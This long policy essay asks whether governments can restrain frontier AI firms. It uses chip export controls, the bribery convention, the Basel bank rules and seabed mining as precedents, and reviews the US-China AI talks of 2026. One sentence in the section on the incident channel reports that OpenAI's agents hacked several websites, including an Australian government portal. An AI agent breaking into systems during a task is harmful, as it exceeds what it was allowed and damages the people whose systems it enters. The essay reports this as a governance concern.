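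An H100 chip has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. By Scher and colleagues' estimates, a company could rent 700 H100s, stay below the threshold, and finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 days. The rule would make it hard to train the largest models abroad, but it would permit runs that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty prohibits. It also exempts computing power used only to recommend products or videos. Officials will have trouble checking how computing power is used at companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which run shops or video apps and also train advanced models.

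### Two governments change their minds

The American government has loosened its export controls as well as tightened them. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for chip exports worldwide. Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), and the Trump administration later shelved it. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, President Trump agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers.

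Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions of the licences. Sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for use in the United States, and could not reduce the production capacity available to those customers. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before they went to China, and the US government collected a 25 per cent tariff when they entered the United States. The tariff gives the government a financial reason to approve more shipments.

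U.S. officials approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional data reported in Business Standard (*How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*). Three people familiar with the matter told The Information that the head of the Commerce Department bureau responsible had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

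Beijing then limited the trade from its side by withholding permission for large imports. It wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter, but it stopped shipping them without saying why.

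A scandal contributed to the tightening of export controls in November. Nvidia had sold chips to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that American officials suspect of sending them on to China. In October *The New York Times* reported that a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Huang was a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. The American government had been investigating the company since 2024 but blacklisted it only on 23 November 2026. Megaspeed denies the allegations, according to Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China*.

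Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). So diplomacy may have protected a company's sales. If so, this counts against the expectation that better relations with China will lead to stricter rules for companies.

Congress has been less accommodating. In 2025 Nvidia led a successful campaign against the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers first choice of its chips. A year later, after the scandal, congressional leaders agreed to include two other chip-control bills in the defence package along with the Match Act, Eastland reports. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require technology that reports a chip's location. Nvidia opposed it, although the company has already built software that can indicate which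 country a chip is in.

### Denying rivals and restraining oneself

These controls have probably held China back. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told a congressional committee in April that limited access to computing power is one reason Chinese companies focus on efficient models and on putting AI to use. He also described Beijing's aggressive drive to make its own chips, which would weaken the controls if it succeeded.

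None of the controls limits how large a model an American company can train, and Nvidia needs no export licence to sell chips to a data centre in Texas. Some of the rules help American developers. The conditions on the H200 protected their supply, and the November rule exempts American-owned companies from the new licences for the five countries if they file monthly reports. Data centres in Southeast Asia that lose Chinese customers are already looking for American ones, according to Mint, so chips that served Alibaba or ByteDance may end up training models for their American competitors.

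Richardson's model of arms races helps to separate the two effects. A country's level settles at x = (ky + g)/a, where y is the rival's level. In the earlier invented examples, both countries settled at 50. If export controls hold the rival at 10 instead, the leader's level falls to 26 in the example driven mainly by rivalry, but only to 46 in the one driven mainly by profit. These results assume that the leader slows down as its rival falls behind. If it sees a chance to extend its lead, or buys the chips its rival can't have, its level may rise.

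The nuclear record shows the same division. Between 1970, when the NPT entered into force, and the mid-1980s, the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 38,000 to about 70,000, nearly all of them American or Soviet, while the two governments cooperated to keep the bomb from others. They limited their own arsenals through separate agreements, in which each accepted limits in exchange for limits on the other.

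Nvidia's loss of Chinese sales is therefore weak evidence that Washington would accept a cap on training. American companies want the chips that China cannot buy, so the controls cost Nvidia much less than they would if it had no other customers. A cap would reduce demand from Nvidia's largest American customers, and voters and officials could not console themselves that it was hurting a rival.

The evidence from export controls mainly supports the view that national regulation restrains firms more than agreements between states do. National officials grant the licences and prosecute the smugglers, and the chip controls grew to cover much of the world without a treaty. Agreement between governments mattered where another country could supply the same goods, as with Dutch lithography machines, or where a country had no suitable law, as in Malaysia.

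This support lasts only while a government believes that a sale would strengthen a rival, and even then a valuable customer or a warmer relationship can lead it to allow the sale. To slow its own developers, the United States would need a domestic law separate from export controls, and probably a matching limit on Chinese developers. The same few countries that control chip production could enforce such limits, but they would have to ration chips to their own companies too.

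## Can rules hold when rivals operate outside them? Bribery, banking and seabed mining

In 1977 the United States made it a crime for its citizens and companies to bribe foreign officials. No other country had a comparable law. An American manager bidding for a contract abroad risked prison for a bribe that a West German competitor could deduct from its taxable income.

Unlike chip controls, which put foreign companies at a disadvantage, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) disadvantaged American ones. A country that limited its own AI developers would likewise disadvantage them. The record on bribery, bank capital and seabed mining suggests that a state can sometimes restrain its firms alone for long periods, although opponents of limits on AI developers argue that no state can. Much depends on how badly foreign companies need the state's market, how easily companies can move, and whether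 the state keeps enforcing its rule.

### From an American law to a convention

Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) after hundreds of American companies admitted to questionable payments, many of them to foreign officials. Companies complained for years that they were losing business because of the law. In 1988 Congress softened it and told the president to seek similar rules from the other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Talks began the next year and led in 1997 to a binding treaty, the Anti-Bribery Convention. According to *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky, 2017), the first signatories accounted for 64 per cent of world exports and 85 per cent of direct investment abroad.

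So the national law came twenty years before the agreement and helped bring it about. American companies that could not get the law repealed had good reason to want their competitors to face the same one. Jensen and Malesky think American pressure also made the convention more demanding.

The convention requires each government to make foreign bribery a crime under its own law, and Article 5 forbids national economic interest from influencing investigations and prosecutions. Officials from other member countries review each government's record and publish a report, but nobody can fine a government that neglects these duties. The first two rounds of reviews dealt mainly with legal texts. In the third, which began in 2010, reviewers visited each country and examined how it had handled particular companies' cases, and the country under review could not block the report. The reviewers complained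 that only one of the 28 cases referred to Australia's federal police had led to prosecutions.

In the four years after the third round began, governments opened 150 investigations, up from 80 in the four years before. A handful of countries opened most of them. In 2013 the OECD's secretary-general admitted that more than half of the parties had done little or no enforcement. Even Britain, now one of the stricter countries, dropped an investigation of the arms maker BAE Systems in 2006 after Saudi Arabia threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism.

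American prosecutors made up for some of this, because the FCPA also covers foreign companies with shares or bonds listed on American exchanges. In 2008 the German company Siemens agreed to pay the US authorities $800 million. *Transnational Legal Spillover*, by Acorn and Allen, found that such cases had no significant effect on whether the companies' home governments enforced their own laws, once it took account of how much each country exported to corrupt places.

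### What companies did in Vietnam

Jensen and Malesky studied whether the convention made companies pay fewer bribes. They could not rely on asking companies directly, because a treaty that makes bribery riskier also makes admitting it riskier. After the third round of reviews began, the share of companies from signatory countries that skipped a direct question about bribery rose from 26 to 33 per cent.

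They therefore put a list question into yearly surveys of foreign companies in Vietnam. A random half of the companies saw three harmless ways to speed up their registration, such as hiring a local law firm, and reported only how many they had used. The other half saw the same list with an informal payment added. No company had to admit to a bribe, but the difference between the two averages gave the share that had paid one. The averages were 1.629 and 1.882, so about 25 per cent had paid.

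The next table divides the companies by home country and by when they entered Vietnam.

| Home country | Paid a bribe, entered before 2010 | Paid a bribe, entered from 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the convention | 30% | 22% |
| Had not signed | 21% | 27% |

Companies from signatory countries therefore improved by about 14 percentage points relative to the others. When Jensen and Malesky adjusted for industry, company size and similar differences, their estimate rose to 19.3 points. Most of that came from a 14.4-point rise in bribery by companies from countries that had not signed, while signatories' companies reduced theirs by only about 5 points.

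Enforcement at home reduced bribery. If a government had investigated or punished anyone for foreign bribery in the previous year, its companies' bribery rate fell by about 8 points, or 22.5 points relative to companies from non-signatories. If it had done nothing, its companies bribed about as often as before. Jensen and Malesky credit the convention with some effect on these companies too, because bribery by companies from non-signatories was rising and these companies still had their reputations to protect.

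The study's evidence comes from one country and mainly concerns one kind of bribe, since the results for government contracts were inconclusive. The list counts hiring a law firm as harmless, though Jensen and Malesky acknowledge that companies can pay bribes through such firms. If the convention led companies to use intermediaries, the survey would show a fall in bribery that had not happened.

The rise among companies from non-signatories may be leakage, meaning that the convention reduces bribery by members' companies but increases it among the rest. Suppose four companies want a licence worth 100, and each pays a bribe of 20 for an equal chance of getting it. On average, each gains 5. If two of them stop bribing, the other two each have a one-in-two chance and gain 30 on average, so a company that did not bribe before may start. *"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes* (Chapman,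 Jensen and colleagues, 2021) uses a formal model to show how the convention could have this effect.

The Duke Center for International Development, where some of this research took place, says the increase was large enough to cancel out the reduction, but the data are inconclusive. About 59 per cent of foreign investors in Vietnam came from signatory countries. If that share stayed constant, the figures in the table imply that the overall rate fell from about 26 to 24 per cent, but Jensen and Malesky's adjusted estimates imply that it rose by about 3 percentage points.

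Bribery may also have increased because Vietnam's economy offered foreign companies more that was worth bribing for after the country joined the World Trade Organization in 2007. But if the convention did cause the increase, companies from non-signatories are a poor guide to what would have happened without the convention, and the estimate of 19.3 points overstates its benefit.

The rules seem to have harmed law-abiding companies less than critics feared. The political scientist Lorenzo Crippa studied investments by 3,871 firms between 2006 and 2011. Companies subject to anti-bribery rules were 27 per cent more likely than others to invest in moderately corrupt countries, but 52 per cent less likely to invest in extremely corrupt ones. Perhaps managers in moderately corrupt countries find it easier to refuse a bribe request when they can say they would be prosecuted at home.

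### The United States pauses

In February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause FCPA enforcement, complaining in the White House's *Executive Order 14209* (2025) that the law had been stretched "beyond proper bounds" and was harming American interests. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Restores American Competitiveness and Security in FCPA Enforcement* (2025), argued that national security depends on American companies "gaining strategic commercial advantages around the world".

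This reasoning is hard to reconcile with Article 5 of the convention. Congress had not repealed the law and the United States had not left the convention, yet one president could suspend most of the law's effect on companies by telling prosecutors to stop.

The department's new guidelines, issued in June 2025, give priority to especially serious misconduct and to bribery that involves drug cartels, threatens national security or harms identifiable American companies. That last priority gives prosecutors a reason to protect American companies from foreign bribers, using a law that once mainly restrained American business.

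Thad McBride's *The State Of FCPA Enforcement*, a lawyer's account of what followed, reports that the Justice Department's list of corporate cases showed only one dated 2026, even though the list was last updated in July. In that case, Scoular, an American company, agreed to pay more than $10 million because its customs brokers had bribed Mexican officials to overlook problems with its shipments. The brokers charged the bribes to Scoular as "reinspection" fees. Prosecutors stressed that some of the money had reached people linked to cartels.

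Prosecutors have continued to charge individuals. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) includes a guilty plea by a former sales manager at an aircraft maintenance company. In November the Justice Department announced its first case under a 2023 law against foreign officials who take bribes, accusing a former Honduran consul general in Atlanta (WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement Of The Foreign Extortion Prevention Act*). Prosecuting foreign officials puts much less pressure on American companies than prosecuting the companies themselves.

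*A Year Later* (Nephew, 2026) argues that the pause and staff cuts have weakened American enforcement and leadership. Some other governments still pursue foreign bribery. Morrison Foerster reports that Australian and Brazilian authorities settled long-running foreign bribery cases in October 2026.

Nobody knows yet whether companies are paying more bribes. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, so a later administration could charge a company for a bribe paid during the pause. A careful company may therefore keep obeying the law even though it does not fear the current prosecutors.

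### Banks that needed New York

The American bribery law took twenty years to become an international agreement. Regulators reached an agreement on bank capital in about five, because foreign banks needed access to New York and London.

A bank's capital is money that its owners stand to lose before depositors do. More capital makes a bank safer, but capital usually costs more than borrowing. After Mexico and other Latin American countries struggled to repay their debts in 1982, Congress told American regulators to make banks hold more capital. American banks objected that they would lose business to Japanese banks, which held much less and by then did more than a third of international lending.

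In January 1987 American and British regulators agreed on a common standard and signalled that they might apply it to foreign banks in their own markets. A Japanese bank could hardly compete for international business without offices in New York and London. Japan reached an agreement with them within months, and in July 1988 a committee of bank supervisors from 12 countries published the Basel Accord. The accord is a political understanding, and each country's regulators put it into effect through their own rules.

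Under the accord, an international bank had to satisfy

capital ÷ (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …) ≥ 8%

where each A is the amount the bank holds of one kind of asset, and w is a weight for its risk. Business loans had a weight of 100 per cent, ordinary home mortgages 50 per cent, and most rich countries' government bonds zero. A bank with $100 million of business loans therefore needed $8 million of capital for them. For the same amount of mortgages it needed $4 million, and for government bonds it needed none.

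Japan won a concession that let its banks count 45 per cent of the unrealised gains on their large stakes in other companies towards part of the requirement. This made the rule fairly cheap to meet while Japanese share prices were high, but meeting it became much more expensive once prices collapsed after 1989.

People still dispute what the accord was for. On one account, regulators wanted to make banking safer, because a large failure could spread across borders. Each country hesitated to act alone for fear of losing business, so a common rule could make them all better off.

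*Redistributive Cooperation* (Oatley and Nabors, 1998) argues that American domestic politics explains the accord better. American voters wanted banks to pay for their mistakes, while the banks did not want to be at a disadvantage. An international rule let politicians satisfy both at the expense of foreign banks. The paper emphasizes that other countries agreed only after the United States had used its power in financial markets to take away the option of keeping the old rules.

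Japan might have needed the threat even if it expected to benefit from the accord, because a country can gain from a safer banking system and still prefer to leave the expense to others. The rule could make banks safer and also help American banks, and that combination made it easier for American politicians to support. An AI limit proposed by the United States would attract the same suspicion, since China could reasonably ask whether the purpose was to reduce danger or to preserve the American lead.

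More than 100 countries eventually adopted the 1988 standard, at least on paper. Banks worked around it by choosing assets whose risk weights were too low and by moving loans off their books. The 2008 financial crisis showed that the capital rules had given little protection, and supervisors then agreed on stricter ones, known as Basel III.

Governments have been slower to apply the last part of Basel III, which supervisors agreed in 2017. American regulators proposed their version in July 2023, and the banks campaigned against it. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision announced plans to halve the proposed increase in capital requirements for the largest banks, but regulators had not adopted this weaker version when the administration changed. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed its own rules until 2027, partly to wait for clarity about American plans. The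 European Union postponed the part on trading risks in 2024 and again in 2025, so that its banks would not face stricter rules than American banks.

Fear of foreign competition had helped spread the 1988 rules, but now it was delaying the new ones. In the 1980s, American regulators were tightening the rules and could threaten foreign banks that didn't follow them. When American regulators hesitated forty years later, nobody with comparable market power took over that role.

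### A mining company changes its regulator

The floor of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico holds vast numbers of nodules, lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt and other metals. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a binding treaty, mining beyond national waters requires a contract with the International Seabed Authority. The authority has issued exploration licences for 25 years, but its members have not finished the rules for commercial mining.

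The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, held exploration contracts with the authority through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. In 2025 it stopped waiting and applied to the United States through an American subsidiary. The United States never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, and a 1980 statute lets its National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to mine the international seabed. Trump had already ordered the agency that April to speed up its reviews. NOAA maintains that mining there is a freedom of the high seas, which states may exercise if they show reasonable regard for the interests of others.

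Other companies have followed. *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) reports that a second company, Deep Sea Minerals, passed an early check of its application in June 2026. According to *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (Alberts and Alegría), the areas in this part of the Pacific that companies have sought or obtained from the United States now equal about half of what the international community has designated for mining. Most of those applications came within a year and a half. Some overlap with areas that the authority has licensed or has reserved to benefit developing countries.

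Nobody has begun commercial mining. NOAA expected to decide by mid-December 2026 on The Metals Company's combined application to explore and mine. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) presents this as a decision on the licence and permit. PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) explains that the agency is deciding only whether to certify the application, and would then still have to study the environmental effects and invite more comments. Van Dyke reported from an industry conference in Japan that a NOAA official had nevertheless promised a first mining permit within 12 months (*NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*).

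Courts could slow the process. In September, conservation groups sued over the certification of an application by The Metals Company to explore the seabed. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), NOAA had failed to release studies and other documents the public was entitled to see.

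Local governments have less power over the industry. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) notes that Guam banned seabed mining in June 2026, but only within three miles of its shore. American officials are considering leases in the federal waters beyond.

Countries that belong to the Law of the Sea Convention could put more pressure on The Metals Company by refusing to process its nodules. The convention bars them from recognising rights to seabed minerals that a company obtains outside its rules. The company still needs someone to process the nodules, and one option is to use existing plants abroad. If countries with suitable plants turned the nodules away, the company would have to pay for new plants in the United States. This would resemble the ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-members. Forty-six countries have called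 for restraint on seabed mining, but refusing a profitable cargo would be harder than making that call.

### What carries over to frontier AI

A state acting alone can sometimes restrain its companies. The United States kept its bribery law for twenty years before the convention and raised bank capital requirements before Basel. But prosecutors brought few bribery cases in that time, and most companies could make money without bribes. A strict limit on training would cost an AI developer much more, and the developer would have more reason than most companies to press for a looser rule.

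The United States could require foreign AI companies to meet its standards before selling in its large market, as it did with banks. This would work best on companies from allied countries. It would work less well on Chinese developers, because they earn much less in the United States than Japanese banks did, and when they publish a model's weights, anyone can use it without buying anything from them.

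Advanced chips are closer to what access to New York was for Japanese banks, because Chinese developers want them and find them hard to replace. American and British regulators let Japanese banks keep their access if they met the standard, but the current chip controls do not offer Chinese developers more chips in return for safer conduct. The controls therefore give these companies no reason to change how they train their models. To bargain as the bank regulators did, the United States would have to be willing to sell chips to a Chinese company that accepted American limits and inspections. Many officials who support the controls would oppose such sales.

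Leading American developers would find it hard to move abroad. The Metals Company lacked a permit, so it needed only a subsidiary in another country. A frontier developer would also need new data centres, though a smaller one could rent computing abroad. The larger problem is that American restraint could make it more profitable for foreign rivals to continue, much as paying bribes in Vietnam may have become more valuable once other companies stopped.

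Leakage also matters more for some AI dangers than for bribery. If 60 per cent of companies stop paying bribes and nothing else changes, officials receive far fewer bribes. But if a single AI system could cause a catastrophe, a limit that covers most developers may only delay it. A rule with partial coverage would achieve much more against harms that grow with the number of systems in use, such as fraud.

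Enforcement by the leading country is the condition least likely to hold. The bribery law depended on federal prosecutors. Companies and citizens had no right to sue over a bribe, so they couldn't turn to the courts when the president paused enforcement. Congress could reduce this risk in an AI law by letting outsiders sue an agency that fails to act, as environmentalists sued over CFCs. A future Congress could still repeal the law, but that would take a vote in both chambers.

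States may have less time to negotiate an agreement on AI than they had in any of these cases. Bank regulators took 18 months to get from the US-British agreement to the Basel Accord, which was quick by diplomatic standards. If the American lead in AI is only about six months, a complete American halt would use it up a year before a negotiation of that length ended, though a milder slowdown might not.

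## Will governments bind the AI firms they rely on?

American and British regulators could pressure Japanese banks in 1987 because they had already decided to make their own banks hold more capital. Neither the United States nor China has decided to slow its own AI companies. Both governments could restrain them with the licences, inspections and trade limits that other industries have had to accept, so whether they do depends largely on whether they want to. Their talks in 2026 are the best available evidence of how willing they are.

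### What Washington and Beijing agreed

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to begin new talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

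Both governments confirmed these terms in writing. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The agreement is a political understanding, and Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to use the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

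The channel also depends on companies to report incidents. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Washington could not warn Beijing until it learned of the break-in. Under California's SB 53, the company would usually have 15 days to report it, and would report to the state rather than to Washington, so the warning could reach Beijing long after the damage.

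Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the two countries would use the dialogue there to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that the presidents had agreed on minimum safety rules. Trump told reporters the next day that there would be some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), but the reports don't list any.

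The most specific result rests on the account of Bessent, who told the television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved. China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the ministry described no specific safety mechanism. The White House had not published an account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared shortly after the meeting.

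| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | Next exchange by November | Next exchange in November |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| General safety (November) | "Joint guardrails", with no list | Prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |
| Military use (November) | A human involved in every major operation, according to Bessent | No specific limit on military systems |
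| Companies' training or sale of models | No limit reported | No limit reported |

Even on Bessent's account, the military commitment is vague. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve the whole operation. It also notes that Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons in human hands. The new commitment would cover many more operations, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

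A promise about military operations is also easier for governments to make than one about companies. Each government commands its own armed forces, so it could keep the promise by changing their orders, without passing a law or asking an AI company to give up a sale. Bessent said the commitment had "nothing to do with competition".

By early December it was unclear whether the dialogue was still active. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reported that Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. An economist interviewed by CNA thought the scandal over diverted Nvidia chips had made such talks less likely, because Beijing could see American officials fighting among themselves and did not know whom to approach.

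Military contacts went better. Defence officials from the two countries met in Washington and Shanghai in November. Trump and Xi were due to meet within days, for the fourth time, at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

### What each government rejected

Before his talks with Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" or anything that would "control and stifle" AI, according to The Standard's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI*. The day before, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney had said it was past time for international rules.

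Trump has been less consistent about working with China alone. On 29 September, days after agreeing to the dialogue, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because that would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). In November he said both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

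These statements are compatible if Trump will accept only cooperation that costs American companies little, such as a channel for communicating about incidents. In that case, he would refuse a cap on training even if China accepted the same cap, because investors would lose too much.

The Chinese government is more willing to call for regulation. Xi has asked for AI laws, technical monitoring and emergency systems, and wants the United Nations to take a leading role. But his government reacted angrily to Dario Amodei's September essay on pacing AI, which also called for limits on chip sales to China. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* described the essay as a "Cold War playbook".

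In the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute explains that Beijing can hardly see what cooperation would consist of if the United States wants its help with frontier safety while denying it the chips for frontier work. A Chinese leader who agreed to a common pace under these conditions might be agreeing to stay behind.

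Chinese experts rejected a general slowdown more directly at a Hong Kong forum reported in early December. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. The speakers were advisers and academics, so their views are not official policy, but they probably indicate what Beijing would accept.

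Gao's exception could be a basis for agreement. Amodei's latest proposals focus on AI systems that build their own successors, which might also rewrite their goals. The two governments could restrict this research without limiting computing in general. They would still have to identify the dangerous systems beforehand, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned at the same forum that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

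### Why a government may hold back

The four big American technology companies plan capital spending in 2026 equal to more than 2 per cent of US annual output, although some of the money goes abroad. A strict limit on training would put part of that spending at risk, along with the construction work and local taxes it brings. Rising share prices also add to pension savings and to tax revenue from investors' gains.

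Investors might sell shares if governments limited AI development. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, shares in several chip companies fell by up to 7 per cent, according to a headline in NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. No government had proposed a limit at that point. The stock market has become more exposed to AI since then, because Anthropic has gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

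Security officials also have reasons to avoid weakening the companies. Bessent says that Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The US military is setting up a new command to expand its use of AI and drones. A cap on AI training could therefore lose support in the Pentagon as well as on Wall Street.

Companies can make these arguments to politicians in person. On the day Trump said that working with Xi would hurt American companies, the heads of Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia were expected at the White House, along with the commerce secretary and the Speaker of the House. The year before, Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied successfully for chip sales to China. Few supporters of stricter rules have this much access, though it does not prove that companies dictate policy.

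Fear of China may be the most lasting obstacle, because a larger American lead does not necessarily reduce it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes a visit to Washington on which several people said that the United States needed a bigger lead before it could slow down, but none could say how big. Qian argues that in practice the answer seems to be "the larger, the better", so the time to slow down may never come.

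Qian attributes much of this to anxiety, with people treating China's ambitions as achievements or assuming that an advantage in another area will soon put it ahead in frontier AI. This is plausible, but the fear of losing the lead is partly rational. Amodei estimates that the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and a Chinese developer that obtained an American model's weights could close much of the gap at once. Congress could reduce the problem by deciding in advance how large a measured lead would trigger slower development, because without such a figure officials can always ask for a few more months.

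Voters may still push governments to bind AI firms. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent said it would be good to slow development. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for a bill, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. But public support for slower development may weaken if it hurts people's pension funds.

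### What governments have already done to AI companies

The US government relies on AI companies but has still acted against one of them. In June 2026, it suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. A few months earlier, during a dispute over military use of Claude, it had told agencies to phase out the company's products, according to *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Jang, 2026).

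The suspension cut a leading developer off from some of its users, which is good evidence that the government can interfere with a frontier company's business when officials see a security reason. But like an export control, it restricted who could use a model and did not stop the company from training a better one.

The phase-out is also limited evidence about pacing. Because the government could turn to other suppliers, punishing Anthropic hurt it much less than limiting every developer would. Together, the two cases suggest that the government will act against a single company more readily than against the whole industry.

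### Could companies sign the agreement themselves?

In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), Ian Bremmer, who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed that technology companies take part in international summits and sign agreements on AI alongside governments. They argued that these companies already exercise a kind of sovereignty in the digital world.

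Companies know much more than diplomats about what their systems can do, so involving them could lead to better rules. They could also begin complying before legislatures act. But companies can help shape a treaty without becoming parties to it, as chemical manufacturers did with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

How much a company's signature would add depends on what happens if the company breaks its word. A company cannot become a party to an ordinary treaty just by signing it, but it can sign a binding contract. After a building collapse killed more than 1,100 people in Bangladesh in 2013, over 200 clothing brands signed a factory-safety agreement with trade unions. The unions could take the brands to arbitration, and one brand paid $2.3 million to settle a case.

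That agreement worked partly because the unions represented the workers at risk and had a strong interest in enforcing it. An AI agreement would need an equally motivated enforcer with access to the laboratories. It would also need a way to bind new developers that did not sign and existing ones that left when their promises became expensive. A government could bind both by making the terms a condition of a licence, but then the licence would restrain companies more than the agreement itself.

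Making companies parties to an agreement could also give them too much influence over its terms. If the agreement required a developer's consent, the developer could threaten to stay out unless governments raised the limit. Governments can consult companies without giving them this power.

The White House accord of 29 September is the closest recent example within one country. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

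An outside auditor could be useful if a company gave it full access, and a board committee might make it harder for managers to ignore a warning. But none of these measures limits what a company trains, and no Chinese company or government signed. The accord is better evidence that the administration wanted to answer public concern than that it was ready to burden the industry.

### Companies that ask for a slower pace

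Some companies say they want stronger rules than the accord. In his September essay, Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating safety standards among leading developers, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call for caution. On 30 November Amodei published a sequel with five principles for American legislation.

The new plan would require companies to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would then examine the model, and the government could block its training or release if the risk was unacceptable. These powers would go well beyond SB 53, which lets each company write its own safety plan.

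Amodei also wants a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build the next generation of AI. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to work on its successor, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait that exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

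Suppose a company produces a new frontier model every 120 days. Anthropic's own rule would keep the newest model out of this research for about an eighth of that time, and a 90-day rule would keep it out for three-quarters. The company could still use its previous model, so progress would slow by much less than three-quarters. But it would lose some of the benefit of each advance, and its researchers would have longer to study the new model.

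Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. If its lead over Chinese developers is 6 to 12 months, a six-week delay uses up roughly an eighth to a quarter of it. Altman says OpenAI has slowed some work too, and that this has hurt it competitively.

Other companies may not be waiting. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A lasting slowdown therefore probably requires an agreement among the companies or a law that covers them all.

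### The antitrust obstacle

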